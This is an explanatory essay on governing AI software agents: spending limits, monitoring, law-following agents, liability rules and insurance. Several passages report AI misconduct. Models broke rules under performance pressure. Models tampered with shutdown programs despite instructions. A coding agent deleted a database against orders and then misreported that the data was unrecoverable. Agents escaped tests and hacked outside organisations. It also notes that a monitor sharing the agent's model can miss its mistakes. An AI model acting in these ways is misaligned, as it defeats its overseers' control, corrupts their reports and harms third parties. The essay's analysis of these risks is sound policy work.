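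A daily cap also has a splitting problem, because losses can be spread across agents or days. Ten agents with caps of $3,000 each can waste $30,000 in a day, and a single agent that wastes $2,900 a day will lose $58,000 over 20 working days without reaching its cap. The hotel therefore also needs a limit on the whole account and someone to read the monthly statement.

Suppose the law sets no limits but makes the company that sells the agent repay any money the agent wrongly spends. The company could then choose the limits itself, using what it knows from thousands of customers. It might let the agent pay $2,000 to a supplier the hotel has used for years but hold a $300 payment to one whose website is a day old. The company would also have to repay a mistaken purchase of $450, which the approval rule doesn't cover.

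Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than they expected. Someone has to notice a mistake like this, and the hotel and the company may disagree about whether it was one.

The company may also be unable to pay. If a faulty update makes the agents of 10,000 customers waste $50,000 each, the company owes $500 million. With a daily cap of $3,000 per customer, the first day's losses could not exceed $30 million. The company is more likely to have that much, so the cap makes its duty to repay worth more.

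### What agents do when a rule gets in the way

The $500 limit works in this example because the payment software enforces it. A company could instead just tell the agent not to spend more than $500 without asking, but agents don't always follow instructions that conflict with their goals.

In December 2025, Miles Li and colleagues published a test of 12 models on 40 simulated work tasks. Each task had a performance target that the agent could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one version of each task, the instructions required the agent to meet the target, and in the other they only pressured it to do so. Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in 30% to 50% of runs. The lowest rate was 1.3%, and the highest was 71.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models in the test.

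In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models follow the rule that agents should stop on command. They gave 13 models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. The models could prevent this by tampering with the shutdown program. The results varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions, but in the worst case a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions where companies normally put their rules.

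The researchers designed these situations to tempt the models, so the rates in ordinary work are surely much lower. The models are also about a year old. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that newer agents still do things they shouldn't, although one incident can't show how often.

Even a low rate of violations adds up across many copies of an agent. Suppose 10,000 hotels use the agent, its $500 limit conflicts with its task four times a day at each hotel, and it ignores the limit in 1% of those cases. That is 400 violations a day. If the payment software enforces the limit, the agent can exceed it only by getting around the software, which is harder than ignoring an instruction. Reed and colleagues likewise conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions is not enough, and that companies have to use technical means to restrict what it can do.

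### Supervising agents while they work

Regulators mostly supervise companies by looking at what went wrong and telling them to prevent it from happening again. Reed and colleagues argue that this doesn't control the risks of autonomous AI, partly because nobody may be able to find out why an agent acted as it did. A language model will explain its reasoning if asked, but the explanation can be plausible but false. They also argue that regulators can learn little from one violation about whether the same agent, or a similar one, will repeat it.

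That second argument seems too strong. Nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do next, but a company can test it in a way no regulator could test a human employee. The company can put copies of the agent in the same situation 10,000 times, count how often they break the rule, then change the software and run the test again.

Reed and colleagues are more persuasive about incentives. A company that monitors its agents closely collects evidence that regulators can use against it, while a company that hardly monitors them can say it didn't know. Reed and colleagues want supervisors to have access to logs and test results while agents are running, and possibly the power to suspend an agent. Much of this supervision would have to be automatic. The Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the authority develop its own AI agents to supervise firms.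 Microsoft funded the research by Reed and colleagues, but their argument for extending regulation to AI suppliers doesn't favour the company.

Kolt considers whether the methods used to control human agents, such as employees and brokers, would work on AI. Bonuses and fines influence people because people want money, but an AI agent may not. Developers could perhaps train agents to value money of their own, but this would create a conflict of interest between the agents and their users. Kolt adds that agents often cause harm because they can't do a task well, and a stronger incentive wouldn't fix that. Penalties therefore have to fall on a company that can change the software.

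Human monitoring is also limited, since people use agents largely to avoid doing the work themselves. Kolt sees some promise in having other AI systems do the monitoring, but they can fail as well. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one mistake in ten. If the monitor's failures are unrelated to the agent's, a dangerous mistake gets through in only one task out of 10,000. But if both use the same model, the monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent, and nearly all the mistakes could get through. A company should therefore avoid using the same model for both jobs. The monitor must also be able to block an action, because people may not read a warning in time to stop it.

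### Agents that refuse to break the law

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from lying to a supplier, and nobody can write a separate limit for every kind of dishonesty. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose holding agents to the laws that people already have to obey. Developers would design agents to refuse to act illegally, even when their users order them to. The law would also impose duties directly on the agents, whereas it now imposes them only on people and on organisations that act through people.

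They consider this most important for governments. An official can refuse an illegal order, and knowing that officials might refuse restrains the people who give orders. An agent built only to obey would remove that restraint. Lawsuits are also a weak safeguard here, because legal immunities often protect governments and their employees.

One objection is that laws are too vague for software to follow. Older proposals assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that today's models can read laws as written, search for recent cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. Their reply is plausible for clear cases, such as forging a signature, but less convincing where lawyers disagree. Saha and colleagues found that language models often gave different meanings to the same section of Virginia's driving code. An agent that refused every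 doubtful request would be useless for tasks like tax planning. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this problem by concentrating on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

Laws also differ from place to place. An agent might run on a computer in Ireland, work for someone in Texas and buy from a shop in Singapore. If it followed the strictest law anywhere, it would refuse many things that are legal for its user, and one country's ban on criticizing its king could restrict agents everywhere. The agent needs a rule for choosing which law applies, and courts often find that question difficult even when only people are involved.

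The hardest objection is that many crimes depend on intent. If a hotel's agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, the statement could be fraud or an error. The concept of intent is as hard to apply to this agent as to trading programs that learn to manipulate prices. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest judging AI by objective standards of behaviour instead. For example, a rule could forbid an agent to state a price unless it has a record of the offer, and an inspector could check compliance without knowing what the agent intended.

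Imposing duties on agents could also let companies shift blame to them. Reed and colleagues describe a similar attempt by the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence. If lawmakers give agents legal duties, they should keep the company's duties in place.

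O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but the experiments on rule-breaking suggest that instructions alone won't be enough.

### How far the comparison with roads goes

Traffic rules are a tempting model for agents. But they rely on features of roads that the places where agents work mostly lack.

Governments own most roads and decide who can drive on them, but AI agents move between websites, company networks and payment systems that belong to different owners, each with its own terms. Warner's bill would partly address this by giving registered agents a separate way into large platforms, which could shut out agents that repeatedly help with fraud. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform to be the user. A company that disliked the rules could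 build that kind of agent instead.

Violations of operating rules are harder to detect in AI agents than in drivers, because nobody sees an agent open the wrong file the way a police officer can see a car run a red light. Most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. Agents can keep logs of everything they do, as Kolt points out, but somebody has to require the logs and be allowed to read them.

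A register of AI agents would have to identify the company or person behind them. Licence plates work because each one belongs to a single car that is hard to copy. An agent can start a hundred helper agents in a minute and delete them when the job is done, so registering each helper would achieve little.

AI agents don't yet have a common code like the one drivers share, in which a red light means the same thing on every street. NIST has started an initiative on standards for agents. The National Law Review warns that without standards, each company will build agents that can't work with other companies' agents and leave gaps in the records auditors need.

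Payments are the main exception. Banks and card networks see each payment before it goes through, know whose account it comes from and use common message formats. They already decline payments that exceed a limit. A government that wanted an enforceable operating rule for agents soon could therefore start with spending caps. A rule about what agents may say in emails would be much harder to enforce, because no intermediary has both the ability and the right to read every message.

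## Liability for harm done by AI software agents

When an AI agent does harm that no payment system or other checkpoint could have blocked, the victims can sue the firm that used the agent, the company that sold it or the company that trained its model. They can't sue the agent itself, because the law treats it as property.

### A deleted folder

Suppose a building contractor tells an agent to free up space in its online storage. The agent deletes a large folder that an architect had shared with the contractor, and because the folder synchronises, her copies disappear too. She spends $30,000 redrawing the plans and misses out on a $20,000 job. She and the contractor both work for the building's owner but have no contract with each other. The contractor rents the agent for $50 a month from a software company, which built it on another company's model.

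In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

### Suing the contractor

The architect's most obvious claim is for negligence, because letting an agent delete other people's files without a backup looks careless. The contractor will reply that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do with such an ordinary instruction. That defence is fairly weak if, as in the *Houren* railway case, the court asks only whether this general kind of harm was foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that being able to foresee the general kind of harm can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the contractor and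 the companies that made the agent.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for purely financial losses, so the architect may have to argue that the deleted files were damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this, mostly in insurance disputes. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona decided that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped the settings from its computers. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. If the court follows the later decision, the architect could get nothing, although she would have a good claim if the contractor's van had crushed her paper plans.

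She might do better under agency law, which governs people who act for others. An employer has to pay when an employee carelessly harms someone while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. Yao suggests that courts apply the same principles to AI agents, though they are not employees, and ask where the agent departed from the task its user gave it. Employers usually don't pay for what employees do on "a frolic of their own". If an agent departs from its task in this way, Yao would apply strict product liability instead. Deleting the folder was a bad way of doing the assigned job, so by this reasoning the contractor should pay. The agent's log would be the main evidence.

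It can be hard to tell what a user authorised an agent to do. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

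Contract law generally holds people to deals their software makes, since otherwise nobody could rely on an automated order. But a seller usually can't enforce a deal made with a human agent who obviously lacked the authority to make it. A similar limit for AI agents would be sensible, and it would give sellers a reason to check an agent's authority before accepting a large order.

### Suing the companies that made the agent

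In the United States, a product liability claim against the software company also raises the question of whether software is a product. Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed.

The architect would then have to prove a defect. One deletion doesn't prove much if the agent does 99,999 out of 100,000 such jobs correctly. Her best argument is probably that a safer design was cheap, such as keeping deleted files for 30 days. Alternatively, Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a badly cast bolt. Makers are strictly liable for such defects, so she would not have to propose a better design. But she would have to find out what was in the training data, and her claim could still fail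 because her loss was financial.

If the contractor has to pay her, it will want the money back from the software company. Software contracts often cap the seller's liability at a year's fees, in this case $600. The contractor would then bear $49,400 of the $50,000 loss, even though the software company could most easily have prevented it. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small contractor probably can't.

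Blame is even harder to assign when agents create other agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy a huge amount of copyrighted material. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the agent's design as evidence about the people behind it. For example, the lack of a built-in check on copying would suggest that the developer had not taken enough care.

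### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Member states have to put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th covered by neither the new directive nor the old one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to December 8.

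Victims must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The safety-rule presumption resembles negligence per se in American law. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

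A company can't use a contract to avoid liability to the victim, and it remains responsible for updates it controls. If the company is based outside the EU, the victim can pursue its importer or representative. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The table applies only if the agent was defective.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
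| Deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| Turns off a home's heating, so the pipes burst | Yes |
| Turns off a warehouse's heating, so the pipes burst | No, it is purely business property |
| Deletes the architect's drawings | No, they are professional data |
| Books the wrong flight | No, the loss is only financial |

Even the family may get little, because the directive leaves compensation for sentimental loss to national law.

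A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could help AI developers, whose systems often surprise them. But the test applies for as long as the company controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating an agent can't escape liability just by showing that the defect was undiscoverable at launch. Member states may remove the defence in some cases.

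The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people like the architect. It covered negligence claims under national law, including those by businesses, and would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The architect's claim therefore depends on where she works. French law generally lets people recover financial losses caused by carelessness, while German and English law usually don't.

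### California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

The California Legislature took a narrower step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

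This law helps the architect only slightly. Under its text, which AGORA's *California AB 316* reproduces, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame one another. The contractor can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can make the nearly identical argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law also doesn't change how courts treat financial losses.

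The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts were likely to reject the autonomy defence anyway. A Canadian tribunal did in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about a discount, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812. AB 316 at least saves victims in California from having to argue the point. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

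Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish enough information about the systems. Neither bill appears to have passed.

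### Who paid for the break-ins of 2026?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Neither company seems to have announced any payment to the affected organisations.

Investigating and repairing a break-in mostly takes money and staff time, so a negligence claim could fail for the same reason as the architect's. The new Product Liability Directive wouldn't help companies either, since only individuals can claim under it. Companies have a better chance under laws against hacking, many of which let a computer's owner sue for such costs.

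Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, though it was not a victim. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST bases its complaint on California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

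Barring the autonomy defence doesn't prove what OpenAI knew, so LASST still has to show that the company accessed the computers "knowingly". The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. It may also argue that LASST has no right to sue, because the computer crime law gives the right to claim damages to the computers' owners.

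LASST also wants the court to prevent another attack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order would work like an operating rule for one company. In November, California also sued OpenAI over the same attack. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

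Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it asked the companies for information and is assessing their replies.

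The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The organisations the agents attacked would receive none of it. It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. ‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already questioning the Act's reach in October. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That seems reasonable once a test has harmed someone outside the laboratory, but a court may have to decide.

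### Which agent did it?

Investigators could at least trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, but Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which nobody can tell whom to blame. A homeowner asks an AI agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

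Arbel and colleagues separate two problems in identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity means connecting each action to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, while "thick" identity means working out which collection of software counts as one agent with its own goals. They consider thick identity necessary because even careful owners can't watch everything their agents do, so the law will sometimes have to deter the agents directly.

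They use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why punishment has to reach the right agent. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never change what Betty does. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to everything. Copies of an AI agent could behave in either way. Deleting the copy that destroyed the architect's folder might not deter the others from making the same mistake the next day.

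Their remedy is the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and its managing agent could give helpers limited permissions, such as permission to read files but not delete them. Banks and websites would check these permissions before allowing an action. A victim could then trace any approved action to the A-corp and its registered owner, without having to work out how many agents were involved.

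Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make agents more careful. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an agent that runs an A-corp should try not to lose the company's assets in a lawsuit. This is plausible for an agent that manages a business for years, but less convincing for one that has a single short task and no use for the money afterward.

An A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If the contractor put $5,000 into an A-corp and its agent did $50,000 of damage, the architect might recover only a tenth of her loss. Courts can make owners pay more when a company is obviously underfunded, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily. Requiring every A-corp to carry insurance would be simpler for victims. The digital keys would be useful even without A-corps.

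### The case for relying mainly on liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that liability should be a main defence against even catastrophic AI risks. Developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires for the most advanced ones. He therefore prefers strict liability, which gives developers a reason to look for precautions that a court or regulator would not think of.

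No company could pay for a catastrophe, so Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 million. Suppose it also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same weakness. If courts charge $100 million in punitive damages for each such accident, an amount a large developer can pay, the developer's expected payment is also $10 million.

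The idea is clever, but courts would have trouble applying it. If the chance of catastrophe is actually one in ten million, the right penalty is only $10 million, and no jury could tell which estimate was right. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an award of $100 million for $1 million of damage might not survive an appeal. Weil accepts that parts of his plan would require changes in the law. A developer could also reduce its bill by hiding minor accidents, or by preventing them without making a catastrophe less likely.

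More generally, Herbosch is concerned that much of the benefit of AI may go to people who don't pay for its mistakes. If a medical agent saves lives but its developer earns only a small fee, making the developer pay for every error could keep the agent off the market.

Weil's plan also does little about losses too small to sue over, such as a shopping agent overcharging ten million people by $3 each. In the United States, people can sometimes sue as a group, but many software contracts prevent this by requiring each customer to use private arbitration.

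Slow courts are an even bigger problem for software agents than for cars. If a case over an agent took as long as *Benavides*, the verdict would concern a model that its developer had replaced years earlier. If the developer was a start-up, it might have been sold or gone bankrupt by then.

### What insurers cover and what they demand

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. A victim could then collect from the insurer, up to the policy's limit, and the insurer would have its own reason to check how safe the agent was.

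At present, the contractor might not know whether its insurance covers the deleted folder. Many business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, a situation insurers call silent cover. Some insurers are now adding exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb won approval to drop AI coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Munich Re and a few specialist firms sell policies specifically for AI failures.

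Insurers are cautious partly because they have few past claims on which to base prices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of how an agent behaves, where it works and what its customers could lose. Even an accurate estimate of the average loss doesn't protect an insurer if all the agents fail together. If 5,000 customers each pay $200 a year, the insurer collects $1 million, but one faulty update that cost each customer $50,000 would lead to claims of $250 million.

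The American nuclear industry faces a similar problem. Each plant's operator must buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. A pool for AI developers would also give them a reason to watch one another's safety. But there are only a few developers, and a disaster could easily cost more than they could pay together.

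An insurer's conditions can become operating rules. The contractor's insurer might refuse to pay unless the agent kept deleted files for 30 days and could not delete other firms' folders. If most insurers demanded this, software companies would probably build it into their agents. In 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company similarly began inspecting the boilers it insured, long before most American states regulated them.

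Insurers can change private rules of this kind when a policy comes up for renewal, while changing a statute may take years. But the public has no say in these rules, and a customer who finds a condition unreasonable can only look for another insurer. Insurers also care mainly about harm they would have to pay for, so they have little reason to stop an agent from wasting strangers' time or overcharging them by $3. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Josephine Wolff, who has studied its history, found that insurers struggled to work out which security measures reduced losses.

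A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. The new Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up such schemes for victims who can't collect from anyone, preferably without using public money. If agents did ten billion jobs a year and their developers paid a tenth of a cent for each, the fund would collect $10 million, enough to cover 200 losses like the architect's. She would not have to prove a defect or argue about whether her files were property.

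However, a flat fee would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. To encourage safer designs, the fund could charge more to companies whose agents lead to more claims, or pay victims and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.
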